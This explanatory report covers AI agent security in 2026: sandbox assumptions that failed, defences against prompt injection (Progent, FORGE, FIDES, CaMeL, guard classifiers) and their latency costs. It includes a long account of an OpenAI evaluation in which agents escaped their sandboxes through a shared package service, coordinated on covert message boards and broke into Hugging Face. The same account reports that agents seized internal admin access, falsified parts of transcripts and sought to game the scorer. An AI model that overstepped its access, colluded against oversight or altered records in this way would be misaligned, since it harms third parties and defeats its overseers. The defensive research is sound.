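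Developers disclosed several cases in 2026 where a sandbox, or something beside it, relied on an assumption that turned out to be false:

- OpenShell's users relied on its own code to hold, but NVIDIA's August update fixed a flaw that let a program escape.
- NemoClaw's setup relied on only trusted programs contacting the model server outside the sandbox.
- OpenClaw's file checks relied on a path still leading to the same place when the file operation ran, and OpenClaw's release notes for version 2.0 say that part of this gap remains.
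- OpenClaw relied on other programs being unable to see the environment values it gave to a sandbox, which can include passwords.
- OpenClaw's tool restrictions relied on every call passing through them, but they did not cover tools that a sandboxed agent reached through the Gateway's local connection.
- OpenClaw treated code from outside contributors as safe to prepare before it entered the sandbox.

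Only the first concerns the strength of the sandbox's isolation. The others involve a neighbouring service, a check, or work done outside the sandbox, so a stronger kind of isolation would not necessarily have prevented them. An incident at OpenAI in July showed how much damage can follow when a neighbouring service fails.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, which evaluates whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access and were supposed to work separately. OpenAI had disabled the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full abilities.

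The agents could all reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages. They used it to leave messages for one another and reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in it. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

Agents built the first message board in May, during earlier training runs, without exploiting a vulnerability. OpenAI had given them shared credentials for the package service, and those credentials were enough to leave messages. The sandboxes separated the agents from one another, but all of them could read from and write to the service.

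OpenAI's account gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first message for other agents on the package service. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service. Around this time, an internal OpenAI team notices forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the evaluation. On-call staff advise that it does not need to stop. |
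| 5–7 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the service. They rebuild it, and the evaluations resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI starts the investigation that identifies its agents as the intruders the next day. |

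### Damage and time to detection

The agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They gained full control of at least one production machine, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some private data. OpenAI says the agents went from one compromised worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

Other organisations were affected too. The agents used the leaked credentials of one company's customer and took over an application that another customer was running on the cloud service Modal. Modal confirmed that its platform and isolation were not breached. Inside OpenAI, agents later gained administrator control of a research cluster and access to cloud secrets. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

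OpenAI's decisive alert came 11 days after the agents regained internet access and about eight days after they first ran commands at Hugging Face. The alert concerned unusual activity around the package service inside OpenAI, and the link to Hugging Face emerged only during the investigation. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion affected its data.

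Parts of the problem had been visible for almost eight weeks. The responders in June had recognised that agents were using the package service as a message board, but OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the board or understand its significance. Their team removed the shared credential and blocked the flaw it had found, but kept the service. Agents regained internet access within about a day of the evaluations resuming.

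The evaluation differed from ordinary use in ways that probably made such behaviour much more likely. The agents' task was to attack software, and some had very large amounts of computing time. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones agents discussed on the message board.

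OpenAI later tested how often a model would attack infrastructure during ExploitGym if it had the instructions and surrounding software of a public product. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold. The result is preliminary and comes from OpenAI's own tests, but it is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from a refund assistant. It is weaker evidence about an agent that an attacker is steering, and that attacker would have the same opening if several sandboxes shared a writable service.

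### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first shut down the evaluation and removed the package service from the affected research environment. In August, it announced longer-term changes to its research systems:

- High-risk programs must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines.
- Technical controls bar those programs from reaching the internet directly or through another service, except for a cached service that some workflows need.
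- Two independent layers restrict their network access, one at the sandbox and one around the wider group of machines.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that the programs can still reach.
- Automated tests, run with OpenAI's own models, look for new ways through these barriers.

The controls on indirect access and supporting services address the failure most directly, because stronger virtual machines alone would have left the package service available to every agent.

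OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which had not covered these evaluations. It now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or an evaluation. A severe alert pages staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI says its current monitor would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to detect this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. An alarm would have helped only if staff had stopped the evaluation, which they chose not to do after the alert in June. The 30-minute rule addresses that weakness, and 30 minutes is short compared with the 13 hours in which the agents spread through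 Hugging Face.

The company paused some training while it made these changes. When it published its account on 26 August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

### How the independent investigation compares

Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research published a separate account the same day. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found during six days at OpenAI. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand full transcripts and did not pay them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, but they say the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

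The investigation by Wijk and colleagues can support only part of OpenAI's account. It focused on 7–13 July and left out the earlier training incidents, the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's response and its planned changes. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. The accounts of the missed warnings and the planned changes therefore come from OpenAI alone.

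The two accounts agree that impossible tasks led many agents to look for ways to cheat. Wijk and colleagues report that roughly 1,200 agents used the July message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack, over 90% quickly took part. Some risked ruining their own task to gather information for the others.

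OpenAI writes more about the agents that objected. Some called the attack unethical and left, and others opposed particular tactics. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents recognised the attack as out of bounds, but most joined anyway, so an operator could not have relied on such objections to stop it.

The accounts differ more on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes agents trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly aimed to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because many could already produce the required answer by cheating but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's shorter account partly agrees and adds that the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

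Agents trying to understand the scorer had a reason to explore any system that might hold information about it, so operators should protect those systems as well as the answers. Moving the answers out of reach might have removed that reason if the agents had been looking only for the answers.

Reports also differ on whether agents have altered the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, by making one command appear in place of another. All the cases were small. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read. Both statements could be true if they concern different records, but the accounts do not make clear whether they do. An operator who wants to reconstruct an incident should record tool calls outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot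 alter them.

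## How can fixed rules check each tool call?

Unlike a typical sandbox, a fixed rule can check the values in a tool call, such as the order and the amount, before the runtime carries it out. A policy engine, which is code outside the model, applies these rules and allows or refuses each call. An injected email may cause the model to propose a bad refund, but if a rule limits refunds to $40, the policy engine will refuse any larger amount.

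### Offering a tool and authorizing a call

When the shop's programmer gives the refund agent a refund tool, the agent can propose any refund the tool accepts. Authorizing a call is a separate decision about whether this agent may now make a specific refund, such as $40 on order 1182 to this card.

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, which Dantuluri and Sundi cite, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, and found that none of them checks each call's values by default. LangChain and LangGraph find the tool that the model named, usually check the format of the arguments, and run the tool. They require human approval only if the developer sets it up. LlamaIndex works much the same way. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer restrict the available actions and the powers of the account key, but within those limits it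 passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplies.

Mellafe Zuvic used a script in place of a hijacked model to send LangChain a call changing a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain made the change in a mock payment system. ScopeGate, a small policy engine that Mellafe Zuvic wrote, blocked the same call because the account was not on the operator's approved list. It also blocked all 48 disguised or malformed calls in another test. An earlier prototype had a bug that let through a payment whose amount was not a valid number.

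The audit is one person's reading of particular versions of public code, and it did not cover Stripe's hosted MCP service. A finished application may still have its own check. The gap matters most with cheaper models, which a shop that answers thousands of emails has reason to choose. In Mellafe Zuvic's related test of 27 models, those priced for high-volume work attempted unauthorized calls in 60.3% of cases on average, compared with 18.9% for flagship models.

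### Progent: rules over tools and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy engine whose rules allow or forbid a tool under stated conditions. In a notation close to Progent's, the rule for the kettle might be:

```
allow send_refund
when { order == "1182" and 0 < amount and amount <= 40
       and card == "card_used_for_1182" }
fallback: return "This refund is not permitted."
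```

Progent applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. If the kettle email leads the agent to propose a refund on another order, the agent receives the fallback message and can carry on with the proper task.

Nobody could write such a rule by hand for every email, so a language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent reads any outside text. The model may propose changes as the task proceeds. Progent then uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to check whether the new rules would permit any call that the old ones blocked. If so, someone has to approve the change, either in person or through settings chosen beforehand. Otherwise, the change takes effect immediately.

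On the AgentDojo benchmark, Progent cut the success rate of attacks on a GPT-4o agent from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report little change in the number of tasks completed on either benchmark.

These results come from tests that automatically approved every proposed expansion, to imitate a careless user. The solver's findings therefore stopped nothing, and the figures mostly show how well the model wrote the rules. With the first set of rules left unchanged, 2.5% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded, and with a person reviewing the rules, none did. Only 6% of the updates needed approval, so the review would not be much of a burden.

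*Bounded Agents* (2026) re-tested Progent on AgentDojo and found no successful attacks. Under attack, the protected agent completed 88.5% of the workspace tasks but only 59.7% of the banking tasks.

### FORGE: rules that depend on earlier events

Some rules depend on what happened earlier in the task, such as whether the manager approved a refund. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, which records every message, tool call and result, along with the earlier events that could have influenced each one. Its rules can refer to that history. One rule blocks an outgoing message if untrusted text influenced it and it contains sensitive data.

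Palumbo and colleagues also wrote rules for τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks with no attackers. One retail rule, close to what the refund assistant needs, allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card on the customer's profile. The agents broke the shop's policy even though it was in their instructions, and FORGE blocked 24 retail calls with improper refund destinations.

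With these mistakes blocked, the average success rate across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. FORGE tells the agent why it blocked a call, so the agent can try to correct its mistake. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 improved most, from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions, the rules caused a larger drop in task completion. Palumbo and colleagues allowed a message or payment only if its destination came from the user's request or another trusted source and the request called for that kind of action. Successful attacks on a GPT-4o agent fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of tasks it completed when not under attack fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. AgentDojo had counted some blocked attempts as successes, and without those the attack success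 rate was 0.2%.

### FIDES: following a label through the refund assistant

Another family of defences tracks where data came from and where it may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives each piece of data two labels. One label records whether the source is trusted, and the other records who may read the data. When the runtime combines several pieces, the result is trusted only if every piece was trusted, and only people who may read every piece may read the result.

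Suppose the manager asks the assistant to refund order 1182 if the customer's email says the kettle arrived broken. The email's "untrusted" label would travel like this:

1. The mail tool labels the text of the email untrusted. FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name, so a hidden instruction does not reach the model that chooses the actions.
2. The main model asks an isolated model, which has no tools, whether the email reports a broken kettle. FIDES forces the answer to be yes or no.
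3. The answer is still untrusted, because the email could have influenced it, but its label now also records that it is only a yes or a no.
4. The main model reads "yes" and proposes the refund. The strictest rule would refuse, since untrusted data has influenced the proposal. The shop can make an exception for yes-or-no answers, which are too short to carry an instruction.
5. The refund goes ahead, with the order number from the manager's request and the price from the shop's database.

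A hidden sentence in the email could still change a "no" to a "yes" and cause an undeserved refund on order 1182, but it could not move the money to another order.

If the manager had instead written "handle today's refund emails", the strict rule would block every refund. The order number would come from the email and be untrusted. The record that the lookup agent fetched with it would also be untrusted, even though it sits in the shop's own database, because the customer's text determined which record to fetch.

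The label for readers prevents a leak that checks on data type and destination miss. For example, an order record might be readable by the shop's staff and the customer who placed the order. If the assistant drafts a reply from two customers' records, only the staff may read the result, so FIDES refuses to send it to either customer. This works only if someone has labelled the records correctly. FIDES also does not prevent an outsider from inferring information from which actions the agent takes.

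On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none succeeded against FIDES. FIDES also lowered the average completion rate without attacks from about 84% to 50% across the four groups of tasks. Some of that loss was intended, because many banking tasks tell the agent to follow instructions in a file, which FIDES is supposed to block. GPT-4o also mixed up variable names, and switching to the reasoning model o1 raised completion of the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

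The test is limited evidence about the refund assistant for two reasons. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that an AgentDojo attack uses, but a real shop could not know in advance which fields attackers would use. They also left out the forced yes-or-no answers, because few of the benchmark's tasks needed them.

Palumbo and colleagues re-tested FIDES's rules and found that task completion fell from 83.7% to 33.2%, while attacks succeeded in 0.6% of cases. But they applied the rules to AgentDojo's standard agent, which reads untrusted text directly. FIDES hides that text in variables so that its rules are triggered less often. The re-test therefore probably overstates how much the complete system reduces task completion.

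### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025) sets the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. A model turns the user's request into a program that lists the tool calls and their order. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that engineers can analyse such a program with standard methods for checking code.

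An email can then supply a value, such as an order number, but cannot add a step to the program. A plan for summarising the day's refund requests would include no refund call, whatever the emails contained. A plan that does include a refund still needs a rule about which order numbers are acceptable.

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent at a time. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), giving each agent in a team its own copy of CaMeL cut successful attacks to nearly zero. Some still succeeded, probably because one agent's output can become another agent's request. A version of CaMeL designed for the whole team stopped every attack in the test.

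*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested CaMeL on newly generated attacks. CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 17.5% to 2.5%, the lowest of any defence tested, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. PromptArmor, which is not rule-based, let 7.5% of attacks succeed and kept task completion at 90%. The percentages are all multiples of 2.5, so there may have been as few as 40 cases. If so, CaMeL let through only two fewer attacks than PromptArmor, but the gap in completed tasks is too large to put down to chance.

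### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

| System | Test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change |
| FORGE | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 152 → 0 | About 84% → 50% |
| CaMeL | New cases in *The Devil is in the Context* | 17.5% → 2.5% | 27.5% with CaMeL |

These rows are not a fair ranking, even where they share a benchmark and a model. FORGE's starting figure is low partly because the unprotected agent already used a simple defence, repeating the user's request after each batch of tool results. Shi and colleagues left out two attacks that try to make the agent favour a particular hotel. An attack of that type accounts for all the successes that remained against FORGE after blocked attempts were excluded.

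The AgentDojo results also come from GPT-4o, and newer models resist the benchmark's standard attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that GPT-5.5 withstood all 949 attacks with no defence, but cautions that stronger attacks might have succeeded. For teams using a recent model, the τ²-Bench results may be more useful, because they show rules correcting mistakes that good models still make without an attacker.

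### Who writes the rules?

A policy engine enforces its rules even when they are mistaken. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on complete and correct rules, but people who write rules by hand make errors. Palumbo and colleagues needed several dozen rules for the retail tasks alone.

Mellafe Zuvic argues that no part of a rule may come from a model's output, even output produced long before the agent runs, because an attacker who can influence the model could then influence the rule. Progent deliberately breaks this principle by having a model write the first rules. Shi and colleagues defend this because the model has seen only the user's request at that point, and they assume the request is honest. As with PAuth, this defense fails if the shop treats a customer's email as the request.

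FORGE's rules stay fixed while the agent runs, but a model can help translate a written policy into rules beforehand. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a correct translation. Their method checks that every requirement has a rule and every rule a requirement. A model then translates each rule back into English without seeing the original, to reveal any differences. This seems a sensible compromise for a shop, because its refund policy changes rarely enough for a person to read all the rules before they take effect.

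Many organisations have already written security rules that no program enforces. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of the instruction files that agents load, in which between 84% and 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the runtime.

### When the plan has to change

For some tasks, it becomes clear what is required only after the agent has started. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email, and the list requires reading other messages and posting a summary on Slack. Progent treats the extra tools as an expansion and asks a person for approval. An attacker's request for an extra tool arrives by the same route, so the protection depends on whether that person can distinguish it from a legitimate one.

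*ToolFence* (2026) has a model make this decision but limits what the model sees. The model receives the user's request and a description of where each argument would come from, but not the argument values, which makes it harder for an attacker's wording to influence the decision. If the model grants the new permission, fixed checks still apply to the actual call.

CaMeL's program needs a branch for each situation that might arise. This is manageable on AgentDojo, where the plans in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) averaged 52 lines and about 4 branches. The plans for agents that operate a computer through its screen, where almost anything might appear next, averaged 213 lines and 40 branches.

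Tasks that leave the most choices to the agent are also the easiest to attack. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks for AgentDojo's tasks, tested an unprotected agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash. On banking tasks, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user let the agent choose the action, and 13.9% when the request specified everything. The shop could therefore reduce its risk considerably by replacing "deal with this email" with a request that names the order and the permitted outcomes.

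Summarising long conversations is also a problem for systems that use labels. If a summary loses the labels, later checks that rely on them can't work. If it takes the least trusted label of anything it includes, a single customer email makes the whole summary untrusted and can block the rest of the work. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately.

### Harmful calls that satisfy every rule

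An attacker can also ask for something that the rules allow. *AGENTCAP* criticises permission systems that cannot tell a legitimate call from an attacker's call within the same limits, and proposes checking where each argument came from. FORGE also checks this, but a few harmful calls still got through.

In one AgentDojo task, the user wanted a hotel in Paris for certain dates and set a maximum price. The injected instruction was to book the most expensive hotel there for the same dates. The hotel was in a trusted catalogue and the user had asked for a booking, but no rule checked the price against the user's limit. FORGE allowed three such bookings in 4,745 attacked runs, all in runs without the defence that repeats the user's request.

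Palumbo and colleagues call this a gap in the rules, and they had already closed a similar one. When a user asks the agent to delete the largest file, FORGE identifies that file from the file listing and refuses to delete any other. They had to add a second rule because the next-largest file becomes the largest once the agent deletes the first and reads the listing again. A careful rule writer can keep adding such rules, but each covers only one way of choosing.

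Other attacks, such as those that lead the agent to recommend the attacker's hotel in its reply, involve no harmful tool call. Shi and colleagues place these outside Progent's scope. They argue that someone who controls a hotel's listing could simply falsify it, which would also mislead a person.

The refund assistant would have the same problem if a customer lied about a broken kettle. The order, the amount and the card would all be correct, so the refund would satisfy the rule for order 1182. The rule could catch the lie only if it also checked the warehouse's records.

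## How much delay do security checks add?

Fixed rules add well under a millisecond to each tool call. A small classifier, a model that outputs only a label or a score, adds tens of milliseconds. A language model that judges each call and explains its verdict often adds half a second or more. The classifier and the judging language model are both guard models, separate models that decide whether an input, output or tool call is safe.

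Most published delays are medians, so half of all checks finish within the stated time. The 95th and 99th percentiles, the times within which 95% and 99% of checks finish, show how long slow checks take.

### Rules, classifiers and guard models

AgentWall is a policy engine for agents that run on a person's own computer. It allows each call, refuses it or asks the user. In *AgentWall*, Aravind (2026) sent it 14 test calls on a Mac, and a decision took 0.198 ms on average. It got 13 right, but refused a call to delete a temporary folder when it should have asked the user, because a rule against wiping the whole disk also matched that folder's path.

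Aravind's 95th percentile, 0.745 ms, comes from only 14 calls, so it is the slowest of them. The order of magnitude is still believable, since comparing a few values with a list takes very little computation. Dantuluri and Sundi's authorization broker needed 2.6 microseconds per decision.

Rules like these do not detect a hidden instruction in an email. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) presents AgentRedGuard, a classifier that reads each tool's response before the agent's model does and estimates the probability that it contains an attack. The median scan took 39 ms on one core of an Apple M-series processor, and the 95th percentile was 72 ms. A version with about a sixth as many parameters took 9.5 ms.

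Dingeto and Leeney reran attacks that had worked at least once on an unguarded agent. Depending on the agent's model, 86% to 88% succeeded without AgentRedGuard and 10% to 11% with it. AgentRedGuard flagged none of 110 realistic harmless responses. Each scan lengthens the task, if only slightly, because the model cannot continue until the scan ends. Dingeto and Leeney argue that users do not perceive this delay because the scan happens between the tool and the model.

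Uber uses a much larger guard model. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for each token. Its median delay on one accelerator was 19 to 25 ms at loads of 5 to 50 requests per second. It is fast mainly because it answers with a single token, "allow" or "block". The server can also reuse earlier work, because about 93% of the input is the same instructions every time.

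Persona Guardrail checks the user's request and the agent's final reply, but not the tool calls in between. In the refund assistant, it would run twice per customer no matter how many tool calls the refund took, and it would not check the payment.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained StepGuard, a 4-billion-parameter model, to check each tool call before it runs and give a verdict with a short explanation. It took 599.9 ms and wrote 195.5 tokens per call on average. Agents made 4.22 calls per task on the AgentDojo benchmark, so StepGuard added 2.53 seconds per task, or 7.24% of the total time. An older guard, ShieldAgent-THU, took 896.3 ms per call and accounted for 12.04% of the total time, partly because agents made more calls with it.

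With that delay, StepGuard cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 25.1% to 1.2%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks change more as the agent works, the attack success rate fell from 21.2% to 9.3%, but task completion also fell, from 73.3% to 66.7%.

### Speed against protection

These systems do different jobs, so their results do not show how much protection an extra 100 ms buys. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, provides a closer comparison by giving several guard models the same 457 malicious and 464 harmless tool calls. Each guard saw the user's task and the proposed call, and had to decide whether they matched. The ranges below cover a Chinese version of the test and its English translation:

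| Guard model | Attacks stopped | Harmless calls blocked | Median delay | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-MNLI, a light classifier | 8–10% | 0% | 204–258 ms | About 1.5 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model | 94–96% | 28–29% | 482–497 ms | 0.7 s |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98–99% | 10–20% | 883–1,163 ms | 1.5–1.8 s |
| GPT-4o mini | 93–95% | 3–12% | 1,023–1,127 ms | 2.9–3.7 s |

BART-MNLI is about twice as fast as Qwen3.5-4B but stops almost nothing. It is a general model for judging whether one statement follows from another, and Ge did not train it on tool calls. AgentRedGuard, which Dingeto and Leeney trained on attacks, is faster and far better at detecting them, although it reads tool responses rather than proposed calls. BART-MNLI's result is therefore a reason to avoid using an off-the-shelf classifier, but it is weak evidence about classifiers in general.

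A refund could well finish sooner with GPT-4o mini than with Qwen3.5-4B, even though GPT-4o mini's checks are slower, because Qwen3.5-4B blocks more harmless calls. If Qwen3.5-4B had an independent 28% chance of blocking each harmless call, a refund with 12 such calls would have a 98% chance of at least one wrong block, and 3.4 on average. After each block, the agent has to try again or wait for a member of staff, and either could easily take longer than the check. With GPT-4o mini, the chance of at least one wrong block would be between about 32% and 79%.

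The shop's routine calls might be easier to judge than Ge's, which would reduce these figures. But most real calls are harmless, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. Ge calculates that if 1% of calls were attacks, about three in four of the calls GPT-4o mini blocked would be harmless, even at its lower error rate of 3%.

The detection rates were also measured against attackers who don't adapt to the guard. On 30 new examples written to evade detection, GPT-4o mini caught 50%, and Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen2.5-14B each caught 63%. GPT-4o mini had also generated the main test, which may have somewhat inflated its results.

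Limiting how much the checking model writes is an easy way to reduce the delay. Qwen3.5-9B took 1,981 ms per call when it could write up to 50 tokens and 303 ms when it could write only 10, while the share of attacks it stopped fell only from 96.5% to 96.3%. An operator who needs only the verdict can therefore save most of the time by not asking for an explanation, but will have less to read when a customer disputes a refusal.

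Ge also timed 100 calls with a complete set of defences: a simple process sandbox, GPT-4o mini as the judge, a signed token and an audit log. The median delay was about 980 ms. The judge accounted for 966 ms, so speeding up the other parts would make almost no difference.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The table below lists the delays in order of size and shows what each one covers. All are medians except AgentWall's and StepGuard's, which are averages.

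| Check | Delay | What the time covers | Hardware | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWall | 0.198 ms | One decision by fixed rules | A Mac | Running the tool, and waiting for a user to approve a call |
| Ge's audit log | 4.1 ms | Saving one record to disk | The computer used for Ge's local models | Competition from other writes, which raised it to 16.5 ms |
| Persona Guardrail | 19–25 ms | One request or final reply | One accelerator | Network and application delays, and all tool calls |
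| AgentRedGuard | 39 ms | One tool response | One Apple M-series core | Any check before the tool runs |
| BART-MNLI | 204–258 ms | One proposed call | Intel Xeon processor | Running the tool |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 482–497 ms | One proposed call, with a one-sentence reason | RTX 5080 graphics card | New attempts after a wrong block |
| StepGuard | 600 ms | One proposed call, with a longer explanation | Not given with the timings | New attempts after a block |
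| GPT-4o mini | 1,023–1,127 ms | One proposed call, sent over the internet | OpenAI's servers | New attempts after a wrong block |

This order is not a ranking of the products. Persona Guardrail is more than 20 times faster than StepGuard despite using a larger model, probably mostly because it writes one token while StepGuard writes nearly 200. StepGuard might be just as fast if it ran on Uber's hardware and gave only a verdict.

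Measured delays can differ widely even for one model in one paper. Pal and colleagues measured a median of 95 ms when they were choosing a model, but later timed the same model at 19 to 25 ms. They credit the new serving system with a reduction of about 30%, which explains only part of the difference. The later timings also exclude network time and apply to input limited to 4,096 tokens.

A shop that wanted a reliable ranking would have to run the candidates on its own emails and tool calls, on the machines it plans to use, and time each refund from start to finish, including any retries after a check wrongly blocks an action.

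### Starting a sandbox

A sandbox adds delay when it starts, and published start-up times disagree even more. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, present a sandbox that applies Linux kernel limits to an ordinary process, without a container. They compare its start-up time with rough figures for other sandboxes. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which presents a virtual-machine product called Edera, times some of the same systems:

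| Sandbox | Wang and Zheng | *Goldilocks Isolation* |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock (limits on a process) | 6 ms | – |
| Firecracker (small virtual machine) | 100 ms | 2.4 s |
| gVisor (container with its own system-call layer) | 200 ms | 0.68 s |
| Docker (container) | 300 ms | 0.57 s |
| Kata Containers (container in a small virtual machine) | – | 1.9 s |

Firecracker is faster than Docker in one column and about four times slower in the other. *Goldilocks Isolation* explains that it measures the time until a container has started, whereas the usual Firecracker figure covers only the virtual machine's boot. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which gives every agent job its own Firecracker machine, relies on a boot-only figure of "low hundreds of milliseconds". Starting a container inside that machine would take additional time.

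Sandlock starts quickly because, like a container, it uses the machine's own kernel instead of starting a separate one. Wang and Zheng did not design it to stop attacks that exploit flaws in that kernel. Of the five, it is the easiest to start for every command, but the shop might want a virtual machine for the PDF reader that opens strangers' invoices.

A sandbox that has started may still not be ready for work. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a container that needed three large Python packages and had no files stored on the machine. It took 17.4 seconds to be ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the packages. Loading a package into a new sandbox took 1.0 to 2.8 seconds when the package was already on disk in a ready-to-run form. Restoring a saved copy of the sandbox's memory, with the package already loaded, took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

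Larger saved copies take longer to restore. In tests of 50 copies, restoring took about 0.32 seconds plus 3.1 ms per megabyte, so a 100 MB copy would take about 0.63 seconds. Putting everything an agent might need in one copy therefore slows every start. But a small copy can lack packages the agent needs later. In 30.8% of the sessions Sivaraman and colleagues studied, agents loaded new packages after their first step. Their solution keeps several small copies and chooses the one that should be quickest for each script.

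Start-up time matters less when the sandbox does more work. Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared containers, hosted sandboxes and cloud virtual machines. The slowest took up to 110 times as long to start as the fastest. On a realistic job that included copying a software project, fixing a bug and running tests, the cloud virtual machine took only about 1.9 times as long as the hosted sandbox. The researchers' employer, Daytona, sells hosted sandboxes, which started fastest, but the narrower gap on the realistic job makes its product's advantage look smaller.

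### A refund with 12 tool calls

Suppose the kettle refund takes 12 tool calls, one after another. The added delay is then roughly the start-up time plus 12 times the delay per call:

| Protection | Calculation | Added wait |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 12 × 0.198 ms | 2.4 ms |
| Small classifier | 12 × 39 ms | 0.47 s |
| Guard model that explains itself | 12 × 600 ms | 7.2 s |
| One new Docker container for the refund | 1 × 0.57 s | 0.57 s |
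| A new Docker container for every call | 12 × 0.57 s | 6.8 s |

The sandbox rows, which use times from *Goldilocks Isolation*, show that how often the shop starts a sandbox can affect the delay as much as which guard it chooses. If it started a new Firecracker machine for every call, the wait would be about 29 seconds.

Keeping one sandbox open all day would avoid nearly all of this start-up time, but files from one customer's email could still be there when the shop handles the next customer's. Graviet and colleagues recommend keeping a pool of sandboxes already running. Taking a fresh one from the pool for each customer and discarding it afterwards would keep customers separate and hide most of the start-up time.

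Whether 7.2 seconds is too long depends on how the customer gets in touch. Someone who emails about a kettle expects to wait minutes or hours and would not notice the delay. In a live chat, it might make the customer think the assistant had stopped working. Most of the wait would come from the agent itself. StepGuard's figures imply that an AgentDojo task took about 35 seconds, or a little over 8 seconds per call. At that pace, 12 calls would take about 100 seconds, including about 7 seconds for the guard.

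The classifier's total is probably a little low because 39 ms is its median time per check, and 12 checks usually take longer than 12 times the median when a few of them are very slow.

### Parallel agents and slow outliers

Running agents in parallel shortens the customer's wait when the agents' tasks are independent. If the email concerned three orders, with four tool calls for each, three agents could handle them at once. Each would wait for four guard checks, so the delay would fall from 7.2 seconds to about 2.4 seconds. The guard would still make 12 judgements and use 7.2 seconds of computing time. Graviet and colleagues make the same point about sandboxes, where parallel work turns the delay into a need for more machines.

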